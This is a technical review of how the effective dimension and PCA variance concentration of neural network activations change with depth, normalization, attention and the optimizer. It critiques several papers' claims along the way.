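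The dimension keeps falling in deep layers, but the decline looks as if it stops because each layer removes a smaller fraction of what is left. In a linear network with isotropic inputs as wide as its layers, the first layer halves the participation ratio, while the tenth reduces it by 9%. Huang concludes that the dimension becomes nearly constant in deep layers because a term in the formula shrinks toward zero. But that term is in the denominator of a fraction whose numerator shrinks just as fast. Once the common factor cancels, the reciprocal of the dimension still rises by at least $1/d$ per layer.

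The main simulations use weights with variance $0.8/d$. The slope of tanh never exceeds 1, so $\chi$ is at most 0.8 and these networks are in the ordered phase. Differences between inputs shrink until tanh acts on them almost linearly, and nothing then offsets the loss of dimensions. In the chaotic phase, the differences stay large and the nonlinearity keeps spreading them into new directions, so the participation ratio should level off at a fixed fraction of the width instead of continuing to fall.

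Makwana (2025), in *Some Theoretical Results on Layerwise Effective Dimension Oscillations*, makes a more surprising claim about ReLU networks. It predicts that the dimension repeatedly falls and recovers with depth. "Effective dimension" here means the exact rank of the matrix of activations, so even a direction with almost no variance counts fully. For $m$ inputs in general position and a network wider than $m$, the main theorem gives an expected rank of approximately

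$$m\left[1-\left(1-\frac{2}{\pi}\right)^{\ell}\right].$$

This formula rises at every layer, from $0.64m$ at layer 1 to $0.87m$ at layer 2 and $0.95m$ at layer 3, so it cannot oscillate. Makwana nevertheless derives a series of peaks about $0.79m$ high, which the formula already exceeds at layer 2. Makwana attributes the peaks to a correction term, but this term shrinks exponentially with the number of inputs and is too small to turn a steady rise into large oscillations.

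The formula also fails in simple cases. At layer 0 it gives a rank of zero, although the inputs have rank $m$ by assumption. For layer 1, suppose the inputs are orthogonal and the layer is very wide. The similarity matrix then has 1 on the diagonal and $1/\pi$ elsewhere, so its smallest eigenvalue is $1-1/\pi$, or about 0.68. This is well above zero, so the activations keep their full rank of $m$.

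The error in the proof appears to come from treating two activation vectors as identical when their pre-activations have the same signs. But two vectors with the same pattern of zeros can still differ in every nonzero entry. Two orthogonal inputs to a wide layer produce identical vectors only if every unit is off for both, which almost never happens.

Makwana reports no experiments to support the oscillations. The measured dimension could still rise and fall slightly in a single narrow network, since each layer has its own random weights, but there is no good reason to expect regular peaks at predictable depths.

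### Random recurrent networks

A recurrent network feeds its activations back into itself through the same random weights, so PCA can describe how its activity varies over time instead of across inputs. Clark, Abbott and Litwin-Kumar (2022), in *Dimension of Activity in Random Neural Networks*, calculate the participation ratio for a recurrent tanh network, whose activity becomes chaotic when the weights are large enough. The ratio grows in proportion to the number of units, but larger weights raise it only up to a limit of 12.6% of that number for the activations and 6.02% for the pre-activations. The activations of a 1,000-unit network would therefore have a participation ratio of at most about 126, which is still too many dimensions for a few PCs to explain most of the variance. The ratio can be much lower just above the onset of chaos. Clark (2026), in *Lyapunov spectrum of random neural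 networks*, finds that simulations of 16,384 units agree closely with this theory. Centering makes no difference here, because each unit's activity averages to zero over time.

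## How do skip connections, normalization and attention change the result?

Skip connections and normalization slow the concentration of variance that depth causes. In a linear network of width 512, 512 layers with both skip connections and normalization concentrate the variance about as much as 11 plain layers. Attention averages over tokens, so it makes the activation vectors within one text much more alike, but it doesn't necessarily concentrate the centered variance of a whole dataset. Most published figures don't directly measure these effects on centered variance, because they describe either uncentered activations or a different matrix, the input-output Jacobian.

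### Activations and the Jacobian

Researchers use the phrase "rank collapse" about the spectra of two different matrices. The Jacobian describes how a network's output responds to small changes in one input, while the covariance matrix describes how activation vectors differ across a set of inputs.

A linear network has the same Jacobian for every input. If the inputs are isotropic, the eigenvalues of the output covariance equal the squared singular values of the Jacobian, up to a constant factor, so a result about one applies to the other. This equivalence doesn't hold for nonlinear networks. In one of Everett's residual networks, the effective rank is about 1% of the width for the uncentered activations and about 90% for the gradients backpropagated through the same layers.

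### Skip connections and where the normalization goes

A skip connection adds a layer's output to its input instead of replacing the input. In the simplest linear case, each block computes

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \beta W h_{\ell-1},$$

where the weights have variance $1/d$. The running sum $h$ is the residual stream, $W h$ is the branch, and $\beta$ sets the branch's strength. For isotropic inputs, one block raises the reciprocal of the participation ratio by about

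$$\frac{1}{d}\left[1-\frac{1}{(1+\beta^2)^2}\right].$$

If $\beta$ is very large, this is $1/d$, as in a plain linear network. If $\beta = 1$, which Everett notes is common in large language models, it is $0.75/d$, so a skip connection alone removes only a quarter of the effect. *Batch Normalization Provably Avoids Rank Collapse for Randomly Initialised Deep Networks* (Daneshmand, Kohler and colleagues, 2020) proves that linear residual networks with Gaussian weights still converge to a single direction as depth grows. Shrinking the branch as the network gets deeper can prevent this.

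Normalization affects the result by changing the strength of the branch relative to the stream. RMSNorm divides each activation vector by its root mean square. LayerNorm does the same after subtracting the vector's mean over its units. The original transformer normalized the stream after every addition (Post-Norm). Most current models instead normalize only the input to the branch, not the stream itself (Pre-Norm).

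Post-Norm rescales the stream to the same size at every block, so each branch has the same strength relative to the stream. With Pre-Norm, each block adds a vector of roughly fixed length to a stream that keeps growing. If the stream starts with a mean square of 1 and each branch adds 1, the relative strength at block $\ell$ is $\beta^2 = 1/\ell$. The loss of dimensions per block shrinks roughly as $2/(d\ell)$, so the total loss grows only logarithmically with depth.

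These are the participation ratios for linear networks of width 512 with 512-dimensional isotropic inputs:

| Architecture | After 10 layers | After 512 layers |
|---|---|---|
| No skip connections | 47 | close to 1 |
| Skip connections, Post-Norm or no normalization | 60 | close to 1 |
| Skip connections, Pre-Norm | 114 | 43 |

The inputs here have mean zero and the layers are linear, so centering makes no difference.

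Everett measured the same contrast in the Jacobians of ReLU networks, whose effective rank collapsed with Post-Norm and leveled off with Pre-Norm. Networks with Post-Norm lost rank as fast as networks without normalization, because both keep the branch's relative strength constant. Removing the part of the Post-Norm Jacobian that deletes a direction changed the effective rank by at most 0.4% of the width, so the normalization step does not cause the collapse.

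Several of Everett's other findings also concern only the Jacobian:

- The effective rank depends on the branch's initial relative strength multiplied by the square root of the depth.
- Networks whose effective rank fell to 1–2% of the width dropped toward chance accuracy on CIFAR-10.
- In a ReLU block with two weight matrices, the branch's Jacobian reaches full rank only if the hidden layer is at least twice as wide as the stream.

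None of these measurements gives the share of activation variance that the top PCs explain.

When input vectors differ in length, one PC can dominate the activations of a deep plain ReLU network even after centering. Normalizing each vector also counteracts this effect. Post-Norm with RMSNorm or LayerNorm gives all the vectors the same or nearly the same length. Pre-Norm leaves the original differences in the residual stream, but they matter less as the branches add vectors of similar length.

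### Why transformer blocks need a second matrix

ReLU outputs have a positive mean, which accounts for $1/\pi$ of their energy after one random layer. In a residual network, each block adds its own mean to the residual stream. Everett's main result about activations is that the block's design determines whether these means reinforce one another.

A block with one matrix adds $\mathrm{ReLU}(W\,\mathrm{Norm}(h))$ to the stream. Every unit has a positive average output, so each block's mean has a component along the same direction, in which all units have equal values. The rest of the mean depends on that block's random weights. Once the common direction dominates the stream, RMSNorm gives every input nearly the same vector, with all entries close to 1. Each unit's weighted sum is then just the sum of its weights, which is a standard Gaussian variable and independent between blocks. The cosine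 similarity between two blocks' means is therefore

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[\sigma]^2}{\mathbb{E}[\sigma^2]},$$

where $\sigma$ is the activation function's output for a standard Gaussian input. For ReLU this is again $1/\pi$, or 0.318.

A transformer's feedforward block applies a second matrix after the activation function, adding $W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1\,\mathrm{Norm}(h))$ to the residual stream. Each block has its own random $W_2$, so each maps the common direction to a different random direction, and the blocks' mean outputs no longer align.

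Everett tested this at initialization in networks of width 256 with 512 blocks, $\beta = 1$ and RMSNorm before each branch, averaging over three random seeds:

| | ReLU, one matrix | ReLU, two matrices | tanh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average cosine between two blocks' means | 0.320 | 0.002 | 0.000 |
| Growth of the stream's mean with depth | $\ell^{0.99}$ | $\ell^{0.56}$ | none beyond sampling noise |
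| Top direction's share of the energy at the end | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.08 |

The cosine was the same for neighboring and distant blocks, as the argument predicts. With GELU and one matrix it was 0.188, compared with a predicted 0.187. The sum of aligned means grows in proportion to the depth $\ell$, while the sum of unrelated means grows roughly as $\sqrt{\ell}$, like a random walk.

The similarity reaches 0.70 even though the means are not aligned, because the stream's mean also enters the later branches and makes their outputs more similar. For two initially perpendicular inputs, each block increases the stream's mean square by 1/2 and their inner product by 1/2 times the similarity that a ReLU layer would produce. Repeating this 512 times gives a similarity of 0.70, which matches Everett's measurement. A plain ReLU network passes 0.70 between its fourth and fifth layers.

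The same calculation shows that where normalization is placed affects activations as well as Jacobians. With Post-Norm and two matrices, the similarity would be about 0.999 after 512 blocks, so nearly all the energy would lie along the mean.

### How much of this collapse survives centering?

Everett's activation measurements are all uncentered. Subtracting the mean should remove most of the 70% in the two-matrix network. The other 30% is spread over hundreds of directions, and the uncentered effective rank, computed from singular values, stays near half the width.

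The one-matrix case looks much worse. To check that narrow layers were not the cause, Everett repeated the experiment at four widths. The first three columns of results give the effective rank as a share of the width, and the last converts the final value to a number of directions:

| Width | Block 32 | Block 128 | Block 512 | Directions at block 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.216 | 0.044 | 0.015 | 1.9 |
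| 256 | 0.229 | 0.040 | 0.010 | 2.6 |
| 512 | 0.250 | 0.040 | 0.007 | 3.6 |
| 1,024 | 0.296 | 0.047 | 0.006 | 6.1 |

The collapse occurs at every width. The values in the last column more than triple, whereas they would all be about the same if the variance left after centering lay in a fixed number of directions.

A simple model reproduces these numbers. In it, every unit has a mean of 204 (512 blocks times 0.399), and the centered variance is spread evenly over all directions, with a standard deviation of 1.5 per unit, the only value fitted to the data. The model gives 1.9, 2.5, 3.7 and 6.1 directions. The collapse therefore seems to come almost entirely from the mean, and there is no sign that a few PCs would explain most of the centered variance.

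Skip connections carry the differences between inputs forward unchanged. RMSNorm divides each branch's input by the root mean square of the residual stream, which keeps growing, so later blocks should add less and less to those differences.

Everett's training results fit this interpretation. With RMSNorm before each branch, the CIFAR-10 accuracies of one-matrix and two-matrix networks were within a percentage point of each other at every depth up to 1,000, even though the one-matrix activations started with an effective rank of about two. Without normalization, the one-matrix networks failed at a depth of about 50 and the two-matrix networks at about 100. Everett attributes that difference to the size of the activations, which grew exponentially in both types of network but at twice the rate with one matrix.

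A normalization layer can remove the mean only if it comes after the activation function and subtracts an average. In the one-matrix network of width 256, LayerNorm on the branch's output kept the effective rank at 0.745 of the width, while RMSNorm in the same place left it at 0.008. With LayerNorm before the branch, the effective rank fell more slowly but still reached 0.078 of the width after 512 blocks, because ReLU creates a new mean after the normalization. LayerNorm subtracts each vector's average over its units, which removes the direction in which all units are equal, whereas PCA centering removes the mean whatever its direction.

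### Batch normalization

Batch normalization subtracts each unit's average over a batch of inputs and divides by the unit's standard deviation. Every unit then has the same variance, but the units can still be correlated, so one direction could in principle contain all the variance.

Daneshmand and colleagues show that this does not happen in deep linear networks. Their theorem leaves out the subtraction of the mean, which makes no difference in a linear network if the inputs are already centered. Let $M$ be the matrix of average products between units. Normalization makes every diagonal entry equal to 1, so the eigenvalues add up to $d$ and the participation ratio is

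$$r = \frac{d^2}{\lVert M\rVert_F^2},$$

where $\lVert M\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries. The ratio is low only when the units are strongly correlated. The theorem bounds its average over an infinitely deep network:

$$\text{average } r \ge \sqrt{(1-a)\,d}.$$

The constant $a$ is less than 1. In simulations, it was below 0.9 for widths above 10, but Daneshmand and colleagues did not prove that it stays below some fixed number less than 1 as the width grows. The theorem assumes that the inputs span all $d$ dimensions, the weights come from a bounded distribution that is symmetric around zero, the branch next to the skip connection is weak enough, and the sequence of layers has a single long-run distribution.

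There is a simpler argument that the activations cannot collapse completely onto one line. If they did, every two units would have a correlation of exactly +1 or −1. A weak branch could never flip the sign, so each correlation would stay the same through all later layers. But because the weights are symmetric around zero, positive and negative correlations are equally likely in the long run. Each correlation must therefore average to zero over many layers, which is impossible if it stays fixed at +1 or −1.

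The full proof tracks how one layer changes the sum of squared entries. With branch strength $\gamma$, the average change is approximately

$$\gamma^2\left[2d^2 - 2\,\mathrm{tr}(M^2) - 8\,\mathrm{tr}(M^3) + 8\sum_i \big((M^2)_{ii}\big)^2\right].$$

In the long run this must average to zero. The last term cancels only a fraction $a$ of the term before it, so $\mathrm{tr}(M^3)$, the sum of the cubed eigenvalues, is at most of order $d^2$, whereas one dominant eigenvalue of about $d$ would make it about $d^3$. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then limits $\lVert M\rVert_F^2$ to order $d^{3/2}$, so the participation ratio is at least of order $\sqrt{d}$.

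The guarantee is weaker than the paper's title may suggest. At width 512 with $a = 0.9$, the bound is about 7. The limit on the cubed eigenvalues keeps the top direction's average share of the energy below about 27%, but ten directions could still hold all of it. (Davis and Drusvyatskiy describe the bound as being of order $d$, but the theorem gives $\sqrt{d}$.)

In simulations with widths from 8 to 256, averaged over a million layers, the number of eigenvalues above half the average also grew roughly as the square root of the width. This pattern held even without skip connections. So a deep linear network with batch normalization can avoid collapse and still have most of its variance in a small fraction of its directions.

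Batch normalization can also reduce concentration that comes from the data. When Daneshmand and colleagues used inputs that lay nearly along one line, the largest singular value shrank over successive layers, while some of the small ones grew quickly.

The evidence for ReLU networks is experimental. In networks of width 128 on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, the rank of the last hidden layer collapsed with depth unless the network had batch normalization. Networks deeper than about ten layers learned almost nothing in 75 epochs without batch normalization, but with it, training accuracy was only slightly lower at 32 layers than in shallower networks.

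But this rank counts every singular value above about a hundred-thousandth of the largest, so a direction with less than a billionth of the top direction's energy can still add one to the rank. The experiment shows that plain networks collapse severely, but it does not show how evenly batch normalization spreads the variance. ReLU also comes after the normalization in a typical layer, so its outputs have a positive mean again.

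Batch normalization is less effective at preserving rank when the random weights have a nonzero mean. When Daneshmand and colleagues drew only positive weights, the rank was much lower, and two standard image networks, VGG-19 and ResNet-50, could no longer fit CIFAR-10.

*Batch Normalization Orthogonalizes Representations in Deep Random Networks* (Daneshmand, Joudaki and Bach, 2021) gives a stronger result for networks that alternate random linear layers with batch normalization. As depth grows, the activation vectors for different inputs become orthogonal, up to an error inversely proportional to the width. This applies to batches that are small compared with the width, since there can't be more mutually orthogonal vectors than dimensions. If the vectors also have equal lengths, the spectrum for that batch is flat.

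### Why attention makes tokens alike

An attention layer computes a score for each pair of tokens and uses the softmax function to turn each token's scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The layer also multiplies every token's vector by a weight matrix. Its output for a token is the average of the resulting vectors with that token's softmax weights.

At initialization, attention gives all tokens roughly equal weight. With GPT-2's initialization at width 512, a typical attention weight differs from the equal-weight value by only about 20%. Each token therefore receives nearly the same average of the tokens' vectors, so the vectors become almost identical unless a skip connection preserves the originals.

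The effect is stronger for longer texts. Suppose the scores are independent Gaussian variables with standard deviation $s$, and the text has $T$ tokens. One attention layer then multiplies the variance between tokens by about

$$\frac{e^{s^2}-1}{T}.$$

With $s = 1$, only 0.3% of it remains for 512 tokens and 0.04% for 4,096. The largest eigenvalue of the attention matrix, which holds all the weights, is 1, and its eigenvector is equal across tokens. For 512 tokens, the other eigenvalues are at most about 0.06 in magnitude.

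*Mind the Gap* (2024) uses random matrix theory to analyze this gap between the first eigenvalue and the rest. It shows that the gap makes tokens collapse as the context grows, in addition to the known collapse with depth. It also proposes a modification of attention that provably slows the collapse. The analysis treats attention as a random matrix whose entries are independent before each row is scaled to add up to 1. Attention computed from actual queries and keys, the two vectors that determine each score, often has several outlying eigenvalues in deeper layers. More than one pattern across tokens may survive in those layers, so the analysis probably overestimates the collapse.

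As Everett recounts, Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas proved in 2021 that a network of attention layers alone collapses doubly exponentially with depth. The collapse is this fast partly because similar tokens have similar scores, which makes the next layer's attention even more uniform. Skip connections can counteract the collapse, while feedforward layers only slow it. Noci and colleagues showed in 2022 that the collapse makes the gradients for the query and key weights vanish, and they prevented the collapse by dividing each branch by the square root of the depth. Later work found that whether a network with skip connections collapses depends on the spectrum of the attention weights other than the query and key weights.

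### One text or a whole dataset

All these results concern the tokens of a single text. PCA on activations usually pools tokens from many texts, and the pooled spectrum can be completely different from the spectrum of one text. For example, if all the tokens within each text had the same vector, each text would be a single point, but a thousand texts could still be a thousand points spread evenly in all directions.

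GPT-style models give a less extreme example, because each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. If the attention weights are equal, the output at position $i$ is the average of the first $i$ input vectors. If those vectors are also independent and isotropic, and the layer is very wide, the outputs within a text of 512 tokens have a centered participation ratio of only about 3.8, because the first few outputs vary a lot and later ones hardly change. But over many such texts, the covariance is exactly isotropic, since no direction is special.

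The model also extends to real tokens, which are not isotropic. Suppose each text consists of 512 tokens drawn independently under Zipf's law from GPT-2's vocabulary, with random embeddings of equal length. Before attention, the mean direction holds about 1.3% of the energy over the dataset. After one layer that averages all the tokens equally, it holds about 87%, because each text's average is close to the average of the whole corpus. But averaging divides the whole covariance matrix by 512, so every PC explains the same share of the variance as before, apart from modest changes from the layer's random weight matrix.

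Attention can therefore make one direction dominate an uncentered analysis without changing the shares of variance in a centered one. If the texts cover different subjects, however, directions related to subject matter could gain a larger share, because averaging removes differences between individual tokens but preserves differences in the typical vocabulary of each text.

Davis and Drusvyatskiy prove an upper limit on the stable rank of the uncentered vectors entering each weight matrix in complete transformer blocks at initialization, including skip connections and RMSNorm. The limit depends on the token frequencies, but not on the width or the length of the text. For feedforward activations, it is the same at every depth. For the other vectors, it grows at most with the square of the layer number, so the guarantee becomes weaker in deeper layers.

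During the training of a small GPT-style model, they also tracked a matrix that records which token occurs at each position. Its stable rank, which equals 1 divided by the frequency of the most common token, was about 26, so that token made up about 4% of the text. Zipf's law predicts almost 9% for GPT-2's vocabulary, so token frequencies in that text would concentrate the variance along the top direction less than half as much as the Zipf estimate suggests.

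Attention can also reduce the effective sample size. If it makes the activations of all tokens in each document nearly identical, 20 documents of 500 tokens provide only about 20 distinct vectors, so 19 PCs explain almost all the centered variance, whatever the true spectrum is.

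## Why do individual neurons not carry the same concentration?

A principal component can combine a little variance from every neuron, so it can explain a large share of the total even when no single neuron does. This is normal with random weights, because the strongest directions they produce have no tendency to line up with individual neurons. Even if one principal component explained all the variance in the residual stream of an untrained transformer 512 units wide, the ten most variable neurons would account for only about 14% of it. Training can align strong directions with individual neurons. In several experiments, this alignment came largely from Adam, a common optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes).

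### Neuron variances are averages of eigenvalues

The top *k* PCs always explain at least as much variance as any *k* neurons. The Schur–Horn theorem gives the exact relationship. If $v_{ij}$ is the entry for neuron *i* in the *j*-th eigenvector, the variance of neuron *i* is

$$C_{ii} = \sum_j v_{ij}^2\,\lambda_j.$$

Each neuron's squared entries across the PCs add up to 1, so its variance is a weighted average of the eigenvalues. Each PC's squared entries across the neurons also add up to 1. Any *k* neurons therefore have a total weight of *k*, with at most 1 on any one PC. Their total variance can be at most that of the top *k* PCs, which they match when all their weight falls on the *k* largest eigenvalues.

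Schur proved this limit in 1923. In 1954 Horn proved the converse, that any list of neuron variances that is within the limits and has the same total as the eigenvalues occurs for some orientation of the cloud. If the eigenvalues are 6, 2, 1 and 1, the four neurons could have those same variances or 2.5 each. The limits apply to every covariance matrix, so a gap between the PC share and the neuron share is not evidence of learning.

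### Weak correlations are enough

Suppose 100 neurons each have a variance of 1, and every pair has a correlation of 0.5. Each neuron accounts for 1% of the total variance. The sum of all the neurons has a variance of 100 + 9,900 × 0.5, or 5,050. Dividing the sum by 10 turns it into a projection onto a direction of length 1, with a variance of 50.5. This direction is PC1, and it explains 50.5% of the total variance of 100. The other 99 PCs explain 0.5% each, so the top ten PCs together explain 55% of the variance, compared with 10% for any ten neurons.

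If the same neurons were independent, each would still account for 1% of the variance, but so would each PC. The two cases differ only in the correlations between neurons. The pattern also doesn't depend on any particular neuron. PC1 would explain 55% of the variance in a recording of any ten of the correlated neurons.

If *d* neurons have equal variance and every pair has correlation $\rho$, PC1 explains $\rho + (1-\rho)/d$ of the variance, which is close to $\rho$ in a wide layer. A random ReLU layer whose inputs differ in length nearly fits this case. In the earlier example, PC1 explains 8.5% of the variance, so the average correlation between two neurons is about 0.085. Someone comparing neurons in pairs could easily overlook a correlation that small.

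The correlations don't all have to be positive. If the neurons have equal variance and their mean squared correlation is $r^2$, the participation ratio is

$$\frac{d}{1+(d-1)r^2}.$$

In a layer of 512 neurons, pairwise correlations with a typical size of 0.1, positive or negative, reduce the participation ratio, a measure of effective dimension, from 512 to about 84. Such small correlations have a large effect because a wide layer has so many pairs of neurons.

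### How random weights spread each direction over the neurons

Rotating the outputs of a Gaussian weight matrix gives another matrix that is exactly as likely as the original, so the principal components of the pre-activations point in uniformly random directions. The squared entries of a random unit vector in 512 dimensions average 1/512, and even the largest usually accounts for only about 2% of the squared length, so it is practically impossible for a principal component to lie along a single neuron.

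Neurons still differ somewhat in variance, because each has its own weights. If the inputs are isotropic, a neuron's pre-activation variance is proportional to the squared length of its weight vector. With 512 Gaussian weights per neuron, the squared length has a coefficient of variation of 6%. The ten most variable of 512 neurons then account for about 2.3% of the total variance, compared with 2.0% if all neurons had equal variance.

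The differences grow when the inputs vary along fewer directions, because fewer weights matter to each neuron and their squares average out less well. If the inputs have a participation ratio of *D*, the coefficient of variation of the neuron variances is

$$\sqrt{2/D}.$$

These are the resulting shares for the pre-activations of a layer of width 512, with inputs that are isotropic within a limited number of dimensions:

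| Input dimensions | Coefficient of variation of neuron variances | Top 10 neurons | Top 10 PCs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 6% | 2.3% | 7% |
| 20 | 32% | 3.8% | 58% |
| 10 | 45% | 4.7% | 100% |
| 1 | 141% | 14% | 100% |

The last row is the extreme case, where every neuron's pre-activation is a multiple of one number. Even there, the ten neurons with the largest weights account for only about a seventh of the variance, which is as large a share as Gaussian weights are likely to produce.

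The same calculation fits Zhong and Andreas's measurements of transformers with random inner layers. At width 512, the top ten neurons held 2.9% of the variance, which is what randomly oriented PCs would produce if the participation ratio were about 60. The top ten PCs explained 31.7%, which allows a ratio of up to about 90, or less if their shares were unequal.

Other initializations can make the neurons more alike. In a square orthogonal weight matrix, every row has a length of exactly 1, so isotropic inputs give all the neurons the same pre-activation variance.

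### What ReLU changes before training

ReLU does make the neuron axes special, because it acts on each coordinate separately. If we rotated the pre-activations, applied ReLU and rotated the result back, we would get different activations than if we had applied ReLU directly. Each neuron outputs zero for about half the inputs and a positive value for the rest. The projection onto a random direction is a weighted sum of the outputs of hundreds of neurons, so its distribution is nearly Gaussian.

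A neuron can have a distinctive distribution without having a larger share of the variance. In the first layer, when the inputs average to zero, ReLU reduces every neuron's variance by the same factor, so their shares don't change.

The second layer is different because the outputs of the first have a positive mean, which gives each second-layer neuron a fixed offset that depends on its weights. Neurons with a strongly negative offset are almost always off and vary little, while those with a strongly positive offset are almost always on and pass on nearly all the variance in their summed input. For isotropic inputs of equal length, the most variable 2% of the neurons in a very wide second layer account for about 5% of the variance.

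In very deep layers of a plain ReLU network, the activation vectors for different inputs are nearly identical, so about half the neurons are active for almost every input and the other half are inactive. The variance is spread over the active half, and the most variable 2% of neurons account for about 4% of it.

Differences in input length have a much larger effect. In the earlier example where PC1 explained 98% of the variance at layer 100, the activation vectors differ mainly in length, so the neurons with the largest average outputs also vary the most. The most variable 2% of neurons account for about 24% of the variance. Even in this random ReLU network, it takes many neurons to account for as much variance as one PC explains.

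A standard transformer avoids this because the second random matrix in each feedforward block spreads the outputs over all the axes again. (LayerNorm breaks the symmetry slightly by subtracting the average over the units.) The limit of about 14% for the top ten of 512 neurons then applies to the residual stream. Random orientation cannot plausibly account for the first layer of Zhong and Andreas's fully trained language model, where the top ten neurons exceeded this limit, at 16.4%, although the top ten PCs explained only 27.3%.

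### Neurons and principal components in AlexNet

*Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability* (Dey, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) contains the most detailed comparison of neurons and principal components (PCs) in a trained network. It compares them as units of explanation in AlexNet, an influential image classifier from 2012. Dey, Taylor and colleagues collected the activations before the nonlinearity for ImageNet pictures, then ordered both the neurons and the PCs by variance.

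The first fully connected layer, fc1, has 4,096 neurons. Its top 42 PCs (1% of the PCs) explain 80% of the variance, while reaching the same share with individual neurons takes the 2,782 most variable ones (68% of the neurons). If all the neurons had equal variance, it would take 3,277.

The neurons' variances are therefore only moderately unequal, with a coefficient of variation of roughly 0.37. Randomly oriented PCs would produce that much inequality if the participation ratio were about 15, which is plausible for a layer in which 42 PCs explain 80% of the variance. Training may well have shaped the spectrum of fc1, but these two counts are no evidence that it made the PCs more or less aligned with individual neurons than random directions would be.

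Dey and colleagues also removed PCs or neurons cumulatively and measured the network's ImageNet accuracy. In most layers, removing the highest-variance PCs reduced accuracy more than removing the same number of the highest-variance neurons. This shows that those PCs affect the output, but they also account for much more of the variance. In fc1, removing 42 PCs eliminates 80% of the variance, while removing 42 neurons eliminates only a few percent. Comparing PCs and neurons at equal variance removed would test whether PCs matter more for some other reason.

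Their third test was a study with 22 participants. For each PC or neuron, the researchers chose points along its direction and found the image patches whose activations were closest to each point. Participants saw these patches in the correct order and in a shuffled order, and picked the one that changed coherently from left to right, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. On average, participants did better with PCs than with neurons in every layer, and the difference was largest in the second convolutional layer and the first two fully connected layers.

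The researchers' method of building these sequences may favor high-variance directions. Moving along one neuron's axis changes one coordinate out of thousands, so it may hardly affect which patches are closest. Moving along PC1 covers a much larger distance, so the patches are more likely to change visibly. The results are good evidence that people can interpret PCs more easily than neurons with this method, but weaker evidence that the neurons have no clear meaning. There are also independent reasons to doubt single neurons as units of explanation. *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024) points to superposition, in which one unit responds to a mixture of patterns.

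Dey and colleagues present only trained networks on their project page. Running the same count on an AlexNet with random weights would show how much of the gap between 42 and 2,782 existed before training. There would certainly be some gap, because the variance of natural images is highly concentrated in a few directions and random weights spread each of those directions over all the neurons.

### Outlier dimensions in trained transformers

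Some trained language models have a few residual-stream coordinates, called outlier dimensions or outlier features, with values up to 20 times larger than those of any other coordinate. They are surprising because a transformer's design doesn't seem to give the residual stream a privileged basis, meaning one whose axes have special significance. Every layer reads from the stream and writes to it through a weight matrix, so one could rotate the stream, adjust the matrices to match, and get the same outputs.

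Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, of the AI company Anthropic, investigated the cause in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (2023). In a model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 residual stream dimensions, a typical layer had 20 to 60 dimensions in which at least one activation exceeded 6 in absolute value over a test batch of about 131,000 tokens.

Their more general test measures the kurtosis of the entries in one token's activation vector. If the model represents everything along random directions, the entries should look Gaussian and have a kurtosis of 3. The measured kurtosis was far higher, but it fell to almost exactly 3 after a random rotation of the same vectors, so the heavy tails depended on the neuron axes.

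This test detects special axes, which don't necessarily have much more variance than the others. The outputs of an untrained ReLU layer with Gaussian pre-activations have a kurtosis of about 5.4, so they would fail the test even when all the neurons have nearly equal variance.

Elhage and colleagues then ruled out two explanations:

- **LayerNorm** treats the axes slightly differently from other directions. The researchers replaced it with a version that does not, and the tails were at least as heavy.
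- **Limited numerical precision** might make it useful to keep large and small values in separate coordinates. But rotating a trained model barely changed its loss. Models trained with fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the layers also performed as well as the original.

The second set of models also showed that the alignment arises in the coordinates that the layers use. When all layers shared one rotation, the residual stream had a kurtosis of about 3, but the heavy tails reappeared in the rotated coordinates. When each layer had its own rotation, the tails nearly vanished, so the layers apparently have to share a set of axes for large outliers to develop.

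The most likely remaining cause was Adam. Adam scales the step for each weight by the recent size of that weight's gradients, so its updates depend on the choice of axes. Elhage and colleagues did not test another optimizer and said they could not conclude that Adam was the cause.

### Testing the optimizer

Caples and Neuhaus, in *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, trained the same 12-million-parameter transformer on TinyStories with Adam and with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) plus momentum. SGD steps in proportion to the gradient, or to a running average of it with momentum, so rotating the parameters before training and undoing the rotation afterward makes no difference.

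The excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 with Adam but stayed near zero throughout training with SGD. SGD reached the same loss after about 16 times as many steps, so neither a worse loss nor shorter training explains the difference. This is strong evidence that Adam caused the outliers in this model, but it is less clear that Adam alone is responsible in models thousands of times larger.

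He, Noci and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, found that the architecture matters too. They use a different kurtosis, which compares neurons after averaging over inputs. If $s_j^2$ is the mean square of neuron *j*, it is

$$K = \frac{\frac{1}{d}\sum_j s_j^4}{\left(\frac{1}{d}\sum_j s_j^2\right)^2}.$$

The minimum is 1, when all neurons have equal energy, and the maximum is the width *d*, when one neuron has all of it. (He and colleagues write that training raised the peak value by over four orders of magnitude in models of width 768, which this definition rules out.)

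*K* is useful here because it divides the concentration into two parts. Dividing an identity in their paper by the squared total energy gives

$$\frac{1}{\text{participation ratio}} = \frac{K}{d} + \frac{\sum_{i\ne j} M_{ij}^2}{\left(\sum_i M_{ii}\right)^2},$$

where $M$ is the uncentered second-moment matrix. The first term comes from differences between neurons and the second from correlations between them. The same formula holds for centered data if $M$ is the covariance matrix.

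In an untrained network, nearly all the concentration comes from the second term. For example, ten random linear layers of width 512 reduce the participation ratio to about 47, so the left side is 0.021. The neuron variances are nearly equal, with a *K* of about 1.04, so the first term is only 0.002. Correlations account for the remaining 0.019, or about 90% of the total.

Training can make the first term large enough to force concentration by itself. The participation ratio can never exceed $d/K$, however weak the correlations are. He and colleagues trained versions of OPT-125m, a small language model of width 768, with different blocks and optimizers. One optimizer, SOAP, applies Adam's method after rotating the parameters into axes that it estimates from the gradients. Their Outlier Protected block removes the normalization layers, weakens the branches, and normalizes the queries and keys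 inside attention. These are the values of *K* averaged over layers, with the limits they imply for a layer with the average value:

| Block | Optimizer | *K* | Highest possible participation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-Norm | AdamW | 61.4 | 13 |
| Pre-Norm | AdamW, less adaptive | 43.6 | 18 |
| Pre-Norm | SOAP | 5.1 | 151 |
| Outlier Protected | AdamW | 12.0 | 64 |
| Outlier Protected | SOAP | 1.2 | 640 |

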